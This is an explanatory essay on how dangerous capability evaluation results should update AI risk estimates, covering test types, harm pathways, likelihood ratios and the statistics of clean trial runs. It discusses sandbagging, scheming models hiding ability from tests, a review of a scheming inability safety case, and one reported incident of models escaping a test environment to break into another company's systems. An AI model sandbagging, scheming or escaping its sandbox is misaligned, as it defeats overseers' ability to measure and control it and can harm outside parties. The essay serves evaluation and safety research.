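# How much dangerous capability evaluation results should change estimates of AI risk

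## Dangerous capability evaluations and the chain from capability to harm

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Developers, government institutes and outside researchers run these tests, mostly on large language models, the general-purpose systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda tied to an international scientific meeting in May of that year, lists the usual targets: hacking, psychological manipulation, deception, AI research, acting without human direction, and knowledge useful for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

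Companies base decisions on evaluation results. In a frontier safety policy, a developer states in advance which level of capability (a capability threshold) will lead it to add safeguards, limit who may use the model, or withhold the model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) counted twelve developers that had published such a policy as of April 2026.

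Evaluators usually follow a routine that Barnett and Thiergart describe in *Declare and Justify* (2024). They work out how the model could cause harm, design proxy tasks that are safe stand-ins for the dangerous activity, and try to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer takes some action, such as delaying release. Barnett and Thiergart point out that the routine rests on an implicit assumption that if evaluators cannot get good performance on the proxy tasks, the model probably lacks the dangerous capability and is safe to deploy. They think developers often cannot justify this assumption.

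### The main kinds of evaluation

The cheapest kind of dangerous capability evaluation is a question set. For one that Zhang describes, virologists with doctorates wrote 322 scenario questions to test practical knowledge of laboratory work with viruses. A computer can grade thousands of answers overnight and repeat the test on the next model, but nobody carries out what the answers recommend.

In an automated task, the model gets a goal and some tools, such as a command line, and works through the steps on its own. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 2 of 10. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, classes both question sets and automated tasks as "benchmark evaluations", but they provide different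 evidence, because a model that knows how a network intrusion works may not be able to complete one.

Human uplift trials measure how much a model helps people perform a task. Researchers give one group a model and a comparable group only the ordinary alternatives, then compare how well the groups do. Zhang cites a March 2026 trial in which novices with access to several leading models answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices with only web search.

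Red teaming is the least standardised of the methods. Experts play the adversary and improvise, following up whatever looks promising. According to Zhang, when Anthropic ran such exercises on Claude Opus 4.6, the emerging view was that the model multiplies a researcher's output without producing truly novel insights. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) complain in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that red teams tend to stop as soon as harmful content appears. Red teams usually don't establish whether a user could have done anything with the content or could have found it with a search engine.

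Some evaluations test a model's capabilities, and others test its safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum notes that many biological evaluations take place before the developer adds safeguards, to find out what the model can do. Separate safeguard evaluations then check whether the finished product still gives out hazardous information. A refusal shows that the safeguards worked that time, but it is poor evidence that the model could not have complied.

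### Positive and negative results

A positive result means that the model showed the dangerous capability in the test, and a negative result means that it did not. The terms work as they do in medicine, where a positive test for a disease is bad news.

Authors differ on which result counts as a "pass" and which as a "fail", although these look like the more natural words. In Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, a model that "passes this threshold" has the capability. When Vaccaro and colleagues write of models that "pass toxicity filters", they mean models that look safe. Someone who reads only that a model passed its safety evaluation cannot tell whether it showed the capability or looked safe.

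Someone also has to choose the threshold that separates a negative result from a positive one. Anterola and colleagues propose that a single complete run through the 32-step network, within a fixed computing budget, should count as crossing a threshold. GPT-5.5 completed the network in 2 of 10 runs, which is a positive result under that rule but would be negative under a rule that required success in half of the attempts.

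### Elicitation and uplift

A model's score depends heavily on how hard the evaluators try to draw out its best performance. This effort is called elicitation, and it includes prompting, tools, fine-tuning (extra training on chosen examples) and repeated attempts. Some evaluators test "helpful-only" versions, which lack the training to refuse, and others make small changes to the model's weights. Too little elicitation can produce a false negative result, because the model performs below what a real user could get from it.

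How much effort evaluators should put into drawing out a model's capabilities depends on whom they are worried about. Zhang asks whether a model should get 5 tries at a problem or 100, which depends on how much time and money the imagined attacker has. For misuse by the public, Barnett and Thiergart think it is workable to give evaluators more to work with than attackers will have. Evaluators can fine-tune a version without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored connection. Evaluators lose this advantage with open-weight models, because anyone can download and retrain the parameters.

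The Singapore Consensus concludes that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst the model could do. David Krueger, a machine learning professor, was blunter in testimony to the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026, which Zhang quotes. He said existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". It is hard to dispute that tests cannot prove a system safe, but they can still provide some evidence of safety, because a competent search that finds nothing is some reason to think there is less to find.

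Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with other resources such as the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues measure it as performance with AI divided by performance without it, so 1 means the AI didn't help. They treat an infinite ratio, which occurs when people never succeed without AI, as a sign that the capability is new to the user. They also want experiments to test the model working alone, to show whether the human contributed anything.

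The ratio is easy to overinterpret because it leaves out the starting success rate. A rise from 1 to 5 percent and a rise from 15 to 75 percent are both fivefold, but the first adds 4 percentage points and the second adds 60. The choice of comparison group matters as much. OpenAI's policy of April 2025 measured biological assistance against the tools available in 2021. The same model would generally show less uplift against the tools of a later year, which include earlier AI models.

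### From capability to harm

In CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), Carter Musheno says that a capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible pathway to harm. Evaluators therefore have to identify the pathway before they can judge whether a capability is dangerous. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common set of dangerous capability tests, likewise holds that "dangerous capability" has no definite meaning without a threat model, an account of who might do what, and how.

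Take a person who wants to start an outbreak and hopes that a chatbot will make up for missing training. Before anyone falls ill, all of the following have to hold:

1. The person really intends the harm.
2. The person has access to a sufficiently capable model.
3. The person gets past its safeguards, or uses an open-weight model and strips them out.
4. The person has or obtains the materials, equipment and manual skill that the model does not supply.
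5. The person makes an attempt, and does not lose interest or end up in custody first.
6. The attempt works: the pathogen grows, survives release and infects people.
7. Doctors and health authorities fail to contain the damage.

A capability evaluation is evidence about part of this, mainly how far a model could make up for what the person lacks at the fourth and sixth links. Other kinds of evidence are needed to tell whether the person exists.

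Anterola and colleagues model expected harm as the number of attempts per year, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. AI could raise any of the three. The probability of success is the product of the chances of clearing each stage of the attack, given that the attacker has cleared the earlier ones. For a biological attack, the stages are planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. They judge that information is the main barrier only in planning and in part of the enhancement work. Elsewhere the obstacles are physical constraints, institutional controls or the need for hands-on skill.

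Because the probabilities of clearing each stage are multiplied together, the most that help at one stage can add depends on the attacker's existing chance of clearing it. If an attacker already has an 80 percent chance of clearing the planning stage, perfect advice there can multiply the overall probability of success by at most 1.25. If the chance of clearing some other stage is 1 percent, help there could multiply it by up to 100. A positive result therefore matters most when it concerns the stage the attacker is least likely to clear. Anterola and colleagues observe that existing tests concentrate on planning and parts of enhancement, while formulation and delivery have no agreed evaluations.

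Simply multiplying the probabilities of each stage can also miss alternative routes, since an attacker who cannot get material one way may get it another way. If two independent routes each work 10 percent of the time, the chance that at least one works is 19 percent. Anterola and colleagues warn that modeling only one route per stage will understate the danger.

Actors also start from different places, which Musheno pictures as a ladder on which each already has some rungs. AI may explain uranium enrichment, but it does not supply centrifuges, so the explanation helps a hobbyist little and might help a state with a civilian nuclear industry. A capability can therefore be necessary for a given route to harm without being sufficient. An untrained person cannot follow the route without the model's help, and with that help still lacks the materials. A trained virologist may not need the help.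 Hacking takes fewer steps because few of them are physical. In July 2026, during an internal test, OpenAI's models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, so an attack does not always need a human attacker to start it.

An estimate of AI risk has to subtract the harm that would happen without AI. For cybercrime, Anterola and colleagues put that harm at about $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90 percent interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Their headline figure for the harm AI adds is $67.9 billion. The structure of their calculation deserves more trust than this total, because they chose many of the inputs for illustration and left out the help AI gives defenders.

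A calculation with invented numbers shows how the links interact. Suppose that over some decade 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack. Without AI, 1 in 50 has or acquires the necessary capability, half of those make an attempt, 1 attempt in 10 works, and 1 success in 5 escapes containment. The expected number of uncontained attacks is 0.2. Now suppose an AI model raises the 1 in 50 to 1 in 10 for anyone who gets its full help. If half of the 1,000 people get that help, the expected number rises to 0.6. If safeguards hold and only 1 in 20 gets it, the number is 0.24. An uplift trial would measure the same fivefold effect in both cases, but AI adds 0.4 expected attacks in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

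*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) proposes handling safeguards in much this way, by multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted use of the model. But a separate chain for each test can miss risks that arise when capabilities combine. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) cautions that a skill of little concern alone may matter a good deal alongside another.

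### Odds, Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

Evaluators seldom learn for certain whether a model has a capability. Their results are evidence, and the standard way to weigh evidence is Bayes' rule.

Suppose an alarm sounds tonight in a household that has a fire on 1 evening in 1,000. The alarm sounds on 95 percent of evenings with a fire (its sensitivity) and, because of burnt toast, on 2 percent of evenings without one.

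Before the alarm, the probability of a fire was 1 in 1,000. Odds express the same belief as a ratio, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, which here is 1 to 999. These are the prior odds. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false: 95 percent over 2 percent, or 47.5. Bayes' rule then takes one line:

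odds after the evidence = prior odds × likelihood ratio

That gives odds of 47.5 to 999, or roughly 1 to 21, which is a probability of about 4.5 percent. Counting evenings gives the same result. In 100,000 evenings there are 100 fires, and the alarm goes off for 95 of them. It also goes off on 1,998 of the 99,900 evenings without a fire. Of the 2,093 alarms, 95 are real.

So a fire is far more likely once the alarm sounds, but still unlikely. Silence has a likelihood ratio of 5 percent over 98 percent, about 0.05, which lowers the probability of a fire from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 19,600. The strength of the alarm as evidence depends on how much more often it sounds when there is a fire than when there isn't. An alarm that sounded on 95 evenings in 100 whether or not there was a fire would catch nearly every fire, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so hearing it wouldn't change the probability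 of a fire.

### Two inferences

Evaluation results can provide evidence that a model has a dangerous capability. Whether that capability leads to harm is a separate question, which depends partly on who is in a position to respond and how quickly they can act.

One inference is from the evaluation result to the model's capability, and it depends on how well the evaluators elicited that capability and how well the proxy task represents the dangerous one. Barnett and Thiergart note that a negative result on a proxy rules out the dangerous task only if anyone who could do the dangerous task could also do the proxy. A positive result can also mislead, since a model may succeed at the proxy and still fail at the dangerous task.

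The other inference, from capability to harm, depends on all the links above, and better testing of the model does little to make it more certain. In the toy calculation, suppose that evaluators start with a 50 percent probability that the model can give the fivefold help, and that a positive result with a likelihood ratio of 9 raises it to 90 percent. The expected number of attacks then rises by 0.16 if half of the would-be attackers get the model's full help, and by 0.016 if safeguards keep most of them from getting it.

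Companies define their thresholds for dangerous capabilities differently. OpenAI's "High" threshold for hacking, in its April 2025 policy, concerns what the model can do, such as automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's, from September 2025, concerns "additional expected harm at severe scale". Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could meet OpenAI's threshold without triggering Google DeepMind's. A positive result on a hacking test provides most of the evidence needed to judge whether a model has crossed OpenAI's threshold, but judging Google DeepMind's also requires estimating how many attackers there are, what resources they already have, and how well their targets will withstand attacks.

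## How a test result should change a risk estimate in theory

A dangerous capability test can miss a capability that the model has, or give a positive result for a model that lacks it. The test's sensitivity is the probability of a positive result when the model has the capability, and its specificity is the probability of a negative result when the model lacks it.

Suppose evaluators could run a test on 100 models known to have a capability and 100 known to lack it. If 90 of the capable models test positive, the test's sensitivity is 0.9. If 60 of the incapable models test negative, its specificity is 0.6, and the other 40 results are false positives. Nobody has such a set of models, so people mostly have to judge both numbers from the test's design. Under-elicitation lowers sensitivity, and using proxy tasks that are easier than the dangerous activity lowers specificity.

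### The two likelihood ratios

Sensitivity and specificity together give a likelihood ratio for each result. A capable model gives a positive result with a probability equal to the sensitivity. An incapable model gives one with probability 1 − specificity. So:

likelihood ratio of a positive result = sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

A capable model gives a negative result with probability 1 − sensitivity, and an incapable model gives one with a probability equal to the specificity. So:

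likelihood ratio of a negative result = (1 − sensitivity) / specificity

If a test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6, a positive result multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 2.25, and a negative result divides them by 6.

Specificity can't exceed 1, so the likelihood ratio for a negative result can't fall below 1 − sensitivity. If a test catches only 40 percent of capable models, a negative result can't cut the odds that a model is capable by more than 40 percent, however rarely the test gives a false positive. Evaluators who want negative results to lower risk estimates substantially therefore need, above all, to raise sensitivity. Sensitivity can't exceed 1 either, so the likelihood ratio for a positive result can't exceed 1 / (1 − specificity).

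People are poor at guessing likelihood ratios. *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* reports the ratios implied by clinicians' estimates of how likely a disease was before and after a test. For a positive exercise stress test, the median was 21, while the medical evidence supports 2.0 to 2.7. For a negative mammogram, the median was 1.0, meaning the typical clinician treated a clear mammogram as no information about breast cancer, while the evidence supports 0.05 to 0.24. AI evaluators have far less data than clinicians, which is a reason to write down even rough estimates so that other people can challenge them.

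### From capability to risk

Bayes' rule turns a test result into a new probability that the model is capable. Getting from there to risk takes two more numbers. Let R1 be the yearly probability of some specified harm if the model has the capability, and R0 the yearly probability if it doesn't. Then:

risk = P(capable) × R1 + P(not capable) × R0

R0 is above zero because people can cause the harm without this model, using their own skill, the internet or another company's AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* similarly uses a baseline for attacks without AI and a separate estimate for attacks with it. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods for updating the estimate, with expert judgement as the prior and new evaluation results as the data.

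Because the two probabilities add up to 1, the formula is equivalent to:

risk = R0 + P(capable) × (R1 − R0)

A test of the model changes only P(capable), which must stay between 0 and 1, so the risk estimate must stay between R0 and R1. A negative result can lower the estimate by at most P(capable) × (R1 − R0), and a positive result can raise it by at most P(not capable) × (R1 − R0). The formula treats capability as all or nothing. If evaluators distinguish several levels of skill, each level gets its own probability and its own risk, and the estimate still stays between the lowest risk and the highest.

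R1 depends on how many people want to do the harm, whether safeguards stop them, and what materials they can get. The test measures none of these factors, and informed people disagree about them. Luca Righetti argues in his 2024 essay *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* that a layperson with an excellent AI adviser might not know what to ask, or might contaminate a pipette tip, and that such skills often take months to learn from experienced scientists. One commenter, who learned to pipette in a biology lab in high school, called this "a very thin line of defense". Righetti and the commenter could agree about what a model can do and still give very different estimates of R1.

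R1 can also be almost the same as R0. Another comment under Righetti's essay describes a hypothetical trial in which novices succeed at making a virus both with and without AI. That result would be alarming because it would suggest that R0 is high, but whether this particular model had the capability would hardly affect the risk estimate.

### A worked example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose the risk is 0.1 percent a year if the model is not capable (R0) and 0.5 percent a year if it is (R1). If evaluators start with a probability of 0.3 that the model is capable, the risk before any test is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.22 percent a year.

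They run a test with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6. A negative result divides the prior odds of 3 to 7 by 6, giving odds of 1 to 14, or a probability of about 0.067. The risk becomes 0.1 + 0.067 × 0.4, or about 0.13 percent. A positive result multiplies the prior odds by 2.25, giving odds of 6.75 to 7, or a probability of about 0.49, and the risk becomes about 0.30 percent.

A stricter test might give a negative result for most capable models too. If its sensitivity is 0.4 and its specificity is 0.9, a negative result multiplies the odds by only two-thirds, and the risk falls from 0.22 percent to about 0.19 percent.

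| P(capable) before | Risk before | Test and result | Likelihood ratio | P(capable) after | Risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.22% | Sensitive test, negative | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.13% |
| 0.3 | 0.22% | Sensitive test, positive | 2.25 | 0.49 | 0.30% |
| 0.3 | 0.22% | Strict test, negative | 0.67 | 0.22 | 0.19% |
| 0.3 | 0.22% | Strict test, positive | 4 | 0.63 | 0.35% |
| 0.9 | 0.46% | Conclusive negative | 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
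| 0.9 | 0.46% | Conclusive positive | infinite | 1 | 0.50% |

The last two rows start from a probability of 0.9. Even a conclusive positive result raises the risk only from 0.46 to 0.5 percent, because the estimate was already close to its maximum before the test. The philosopher Elliott Sober, in an article on absence of evidence, defines the strength of evidence by the likelihood ratio and notes that other measures would need other definitions. By his definition, a conclusive positive result is the strongest possible evidence, but it can still leave a risk estimate almost unchanged.

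### Which result moves the estimate more

Before a test, a consistent estimate equals the average of the two estimates that could follow it, weighted by the probability of each result. If it didn't, evaluators would already know which way the test was going to push them on average, and they ought to have moved beforehand. It follows that:

P(positive) × rise after a positive = P(negative) × fall after a negative

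So the less likely result always moves the estimate further, in percentage points. In the example, the sensitive test gives a positive result 55 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4). A negative result is slightly less likely, so it moves the estimate slightly further, by 0.093 percentage points compared with 0.076 for a positive result. The strict test gives a positive result only 19 percent of the time, and a positive result moves the estimate more than four times as far as a negative one.

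A positive result therefore matters more when people had good reason to expect a negative one. Suppose R0 and R1 are the same as before, but the probability of capability is only 0.02 and the test has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.95. The risk starts at 0.108 percent. A negative result lowers it only to 0.101 percent, while a positive result nearly doubles it to 0.207 percent.

The position reverses when the probability of capability is high, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) anticipates that developers will reach that point. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. Early safety cases will probably argue that the model is too weak to be dangerous. If progress continues, systems will eventually cross the capability thresholds, and developers will have to argue instead that nobody will manage to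 use the capabilities for unacceptable harm. P(capable) in the formula is then close to 1, and nearly all the remaining argument is about R1.

### The maxim that negative results say more

Many people who work on evaluations think that negative results put a tight upper limit on risk, while positive results provide little information. Righetti argues that a model that can't do the test is probably safe, but one that can may or may not be dangerous. For example, a model that answers hard virology questions may be unable to debug a laboratory protocol, and one that debugs protocols for experts may be unable to teach a beginner.

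The same thing happens in medicine when a test detects a condition that is necessary for a disease but much more common than the disease. Perneger, Szeless and Rougemont (2006), in *Utility of the detection of Plasmodium parasites for the diagnosis of malaria*, calculated how much a blood test for the parasite helps a doctor diagnose a patient with a fever. Everyone ill with malaria carries the parasite, but where malaria is common, many healthy people carry it too, and they get fevers from other causes. If a share x of the population carries the parasite, the likelihood ratio of a positive result can't exceed 1/x, even if the test is never wrong. Where half the population are carriers, a positive result can at most double the odds of malaria. A negative result from a test with 95 percent sensitivity and 99 percent specificity still multiplies the odds against malaria by about 10.

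Many dangerous capability tests work like this. Suppose every model that could guide a novice through virus production can also answer hard virology questions. Among models that couldn't guide the novice, x is the share that can still answer the questions. As models improve, x rises, and a positive result on the same questions becomes weaker evidence that a model could guide a novice. Companies respond by making the tests harder, as Righetti describes.

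A negative result on a harder test is weaker evidence that the capability is absent. The malaria figures also show this drawback. When Perneger and colleagues counted only high parasite levels as positive, positive results became more useful, but a negative result multiplied the odds against malaria by at most 5, down from nearly 20. An evaluator can avoid this trade-off by running an easy test to rule the capability out and a hard one to rule it in.

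The maxim also has to do with disagreement. Suppose everyone accepts that R0 is 0.1 percent and P(capable) is 0.3, but opinions on R1 run from 0.15 to 2 percent. Before the test, their risk estimates run from about 0.12 to 0.67 percent. A conclusive negative result brings everyone to 0.1 percent. A conclusive positive result moves each person to their own value of R1, so the range widens to between 0.15 and 2 percent. Everyone has raised their estimate, some almost threefold, but they agree less than before. People who complain that a positive result "doesn't tell us much" may be noticing the wider disagreement and overlooking how far the estimates moved.

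Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a success conclusively establishes that the model has the capability, while failing to find a capability puts no upper limit on what the model can do. Their view of successes is compatible with Righetti's, although it looks like the opposite, because the two concern different claims. Barnett and Thiergart are talking about the skill tested. A model that has broken into a test server can break into that server, so specificity for that narrow claim is close to 1. Righetti is talking about the ability to cause a catastrophe, for which the same test may have low specificity. They do disagree about sensitivity. Righetti's maxim depends on sensitivity being high, which Barnett and Thiergart think nobody can vouch for.

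### Where the maxim breaks down

Developers sometimes rely on the maxim explicitly. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes a description of some hacking challenges as "effective rule-out evaluations", on the grounds that consistent success in them is probably a minimum requirement for giving meaningful help in cyber operations. *Safety Cases* (2024) lists what such an "inability argument" has to assume. Fine-tuning must reliably bring out the model's skill at the proxy tasks. A model that can't do the proxy tasks must also be unable to carry out the harmful strategies the red team identified, and the red team must be about as good as users at finding strategies. The model must also stay incapable while it learns or people modify it. The maxim holds when all of these are true and R0 is low, but it can fail in three ways.

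Because the strict test in the example has low sensitivity, a negative result lowered the risk only from 0.22 percent to 0.19 percent. A developer who announced that the model had shown no dangerous capability would be reporting very weak evidence. Righetti unintentionally gives an example when he imagines a chief executive who is relieved that models do badly at troubleshooting protocols. He notes in a footnote that in the real study the human experts could use tools and the models could not. With web search, the models might have done much better. Running too few trials also weakens a negative finding, and Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, judge several widely cited negative findings to be statistically underpowered. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging.

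**The harm may not require the tested capability.** *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, or covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. Google DeepMind reasoned that a scheming model would need both situational awareness and the stealth of the most skilled humans, and that Gemini did poorly on tests of these. The reviewers replied that severe harm may not need such stealth. Software failures have caused large losses without anyone hiding anything. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, with estimated losses of at least $2 billion in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a bad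 software deployment sent over four million orders in 45 minutes.

Both examples were accidents, so they show that a damaging change can get past ordinary controls, but not that a scheming model could get a change of its choosing past them. Knight Capital's loss was also below the $1 billion that the reviewers set as the financial threshold for severe harm. The examples still give some reason to doubt that stealth is necessary, and if it isn't, the negative result should lower the risk estimate by much less. In the formula, a route to harm that doesn't require the tested capability raises R0. With R0 at 0.4 percent instead of 0.1 percent, the sensitive test's negative result lowers the estimated risk from 0.43 percent to about 0.41 percent.

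A negative result describes the model on the day of the test, with the tools it had then, and the model may improve later. Barnett and Thiergart cite GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5 percent of a set of software flaws in one benchmark and 71 percent after a team at Google gave it better tools. In the earlier example of the sensitive test, a negative result left a 1 in 15 probability that the model had the capability. If there is a 20 percent chance that new tools or extra training give the capability to a model that lacked it within a year, that probability rises to about 25 percent and the risk to 0.20 percent. This reverses four-fifths of the reduction in risk from the negative result. The test was still worth running, because without it the same improvements would have raised the estimate to about 0.28 percent.

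Some developers also apply a negative result to later models. Barrett and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's documentation for Gemini 2.5 Pro assumes that if a model stays below an alert threshold, models developed before the next regular test will stay below the dangerous level. They object that situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth make a product more useful, so the developer is working to increase abilities that the argument assumes are absent. They want a safety case to state what observed behaviour would make it invalid. Barnett and Thiergart doubt the whole idea of an alert threshold. It relies on weaker "precursor" skills appearing well before the dangerous ones, but one advance could produce both at once.

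### When absence of evidence is evidence of absence

*Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (2007), an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, opens with a story taken from the psychologist Robyn Dawes. In February 1942 Earl Warren, then a senior Californian official, testified to a congressional hearing about Japanese Americans. When a questioner pointed out that there had been no sabotage so far, Warren called this "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". But sabotage would have been evidence of a hidden network of saboteurs, so the absence of sabotage had to be evidence against one, at least a little.

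The proof, given in the Read the Sequences version of Yudkowsky's essay, is the averaging argument again. The probability before an observation lies between the probabilities after seeing it and after not seeing it, so if seeing it raises the probability, not seeing it lowers it. A negative result on a capability test is therefore evidence that the capability is absent whenever capable models are more likely than incapable ones to test positive, that is, when sensitivity exceeds 1 − specificity. Someone who would have taken a positive result as a warning can't dismiss a negative result as no evidence, but they can call it weak evidence, as Barnett and Thiergart mostly do.

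Warren's reasoning could be right about a test, but only in the unusual case where capable models test positive less often than incapable ones. Suppose that capable models recognise the test and hide their ability so well that only 2 percent test positive, while 10 percent of incapable models test positive by luck. The likelihood ratio of a negative result is then 0.98 / 0.9, or about 1.09, so a negative result slightly raises the probability of capability. Suspecting that capable models sandbag is not enough to justify this inference.

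In *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, Brewer objects to the view that absence of evidence counts against a claim only when finding evidence was "highly expected". Scientists who study the deep past routinely use absence of evidence, although most traces never survive. He argues that this is warranted because it gives researchers a scaffold for investigating related hypotheses. The likelihood ratio already allows weak inferences of this kind, since it only requires that the evidence be more expected if the claim is true than if it is false. But Brewer's suggestion is a sensible way to treat a weak negative result in AI testing, because it gives evaluators things to check, such as whether the model had the right tools and whether it was trying.

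How much a negative result should change a risk estimate also depends on how broad a claim it has to support. Barrett and colleagues assessed whether each piece of evidence in Google DeepMind's case was more likely if the claim was true than if it was false. They found moderate support for the claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on Google DeepMind's own tasks, but only weak support for the claim that it lacks such stealth in deployment. They declined to publish likelihood ratios because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the pieces of evidence overlapped, and the main disputes were about whether the tests measured the right thing and carried over to real use. The two reviewers who rated the evidence found that doing so made them examine it from different angles, but they did not find the ratings directly useful.

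## What zero successes, or one, in a series of trials can show

Evaluators usually give a model many attempts at a dangerous task, and a negative result often means that every attempt failed. How much that result shows depends on the number of attempts. A model that succeeds on average once in 200 attempts will still fail 20 in a row about 90 percent of the time.

### The upper bound after a clean run

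Call a series of trials with no successes a clean run. Suppose the model has the same probability p of success in every trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't change the chances in another. The probability of a clean run of n trials is then (1 − p)^n. A high success rate makes a clean run unlikely, so a clean run is evidence against high rates. The usual convention is to rule out every rate that would produce a clean run less than 5 percent of the time. The boundary lies where

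(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the exact 95 percent upper bound. Taking logarithms gives a simple approximation. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (Colombi, Beraha and colleagues, 2026) credits the classic discussion to a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, who stressed that seeing no adverse events doesn't justify concluding that the risk is zero.

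After 20 trials with no successes, the exact bound is 13.9 percent and the rule of three gives 15 percent. After 520, they nearly agree, at 0.57 and 0.58 percent. Getting the exact bound below 0.1 percent takes 2,995 trials with no successes.

The 95 percent describes the method, which would give a bound above the true rate at least 95 percent of the time if evaluators repeated the whole test many times. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026), which derives the same bound for a detector of AI-written text, cautions that it is not a probability distribution for the true rate. Getting one requires prior beliefs. An evaluator who initially thought every rate from 0 to 100 percent equally plausible would, after 520 clean trials, be 95 percent sure that the rate was below 0.57 percent, which is almost exactly the same as the bound. But one who already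 suspected a rate of about 0.1 percent would learn very little from those trials.

The error bars that evaluators often use are also unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that methods based on the central limit theorem, which treat an average as if it followed a bell curve, usually understate the uncertainty badly when a benchmark is small. The problem is most extreme when no trial succeeds. The standard formula multiplies the observed success rate by one minus that rate, so a rate of zero gives an error bar of zero width, whether there were 5 trials or 5,000.

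Exact methods avoid this error, but they can't show that a success is impossible. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the lower limit of an exact interval often stays at zero when harmful outputs are rare. When no trial succeeds, the lower limit is always zero, so the interval is consistent with both a model that never succeeds and one that occasionally does.

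Occasional success may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly. If a model's true success rate is at the 0.57 percent bound, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 44 percent chance of at least one success, and one who makes 520 has a 95 percent chance. Repeated attempts matter more in hacking, where the attacker can usually see which one worked, than in virology, where a novice may not be able to tell a correct protocol from a wrong one.

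Singh's October 2026 preprint, *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, treats a zero count with the right caution. An AI agent doing simulated banking tasks committed no security violations in 20 trials without an attack, but Singh used 16.8 percent as its reference rate instead of zero. That figure is higher than the one-sided bound of 13.9 percent because it matches the top of a two-sided interval, which allows only a 2.5 percent chance of error on the upper side instead of 5 percent.

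### Bounding one rate and comparing two

Showing that a new model's rate of harmful outputs is half the old one's takes far more data than showing that a model's rate is below 1 percent. If the true rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 520 prompts will produce about 5 harmful outputs from the old model and 2 or 3 from the new one, and chance alone often produces a gap of that size.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, a July 2026 preprint, Kaur (2026) calculated the statistical power of existing test sets, meaning the probability that they would detect such a halving if it existed. Kaur is the sole author and works at a security company's research lab. The power is 22.6 percent with AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, and only 59.3 percent with the largest of the eight test sets examined, which has 2,100 items. Reaching 80 percent would take about 3,679 prompts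 for each model. By contrast, 299 prompts without a success are enough to put the upper bound for one model below 1 percent.

A benchmark's low statistical power may be a valid objection to a comparison between models but irrelevant to a claim about one model. A developer with a clean run shouldn't announce an improvement over the previous model unless that model did noticeably worse on the same prompts.

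Most of Kaur's examples concern whether a model complies with harmful requests, which depends on its safeguards as well as its capabilities. The same arithmetic applies to attempts at a capability task.

### The likelihood ratio of a clean run

An upper bound doesn't tell an evaluator how far to change a prior belief. For that, Kaur uses a likelihood ratio, comparing the hypothesis that the harm rate is some higher value pu with the hypothesis that it is some lower value ps:

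likelihood ratio of a clean run = [(1 − pu) / (1 − ps)]^n

A run of 520 prompts with no successes is 0.77 times as likely if the model's success rate is 0.1 percent as it is if the rate is 0.05 percent. Someone who started with even odds between the two rates would end with a 44 percent probability that the higher one was right. Even a model with the higher rate would have no successes in 59 percent of such runs.

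If there is one harmful output in the n trials, it contributes a factor of pu/ps and the other n − 1 trials contribute the same factor as before:

likelihood ratio of one harmful output = (pu / ps) × [(1 − pu) / (1 − ps)]^(n − 1)

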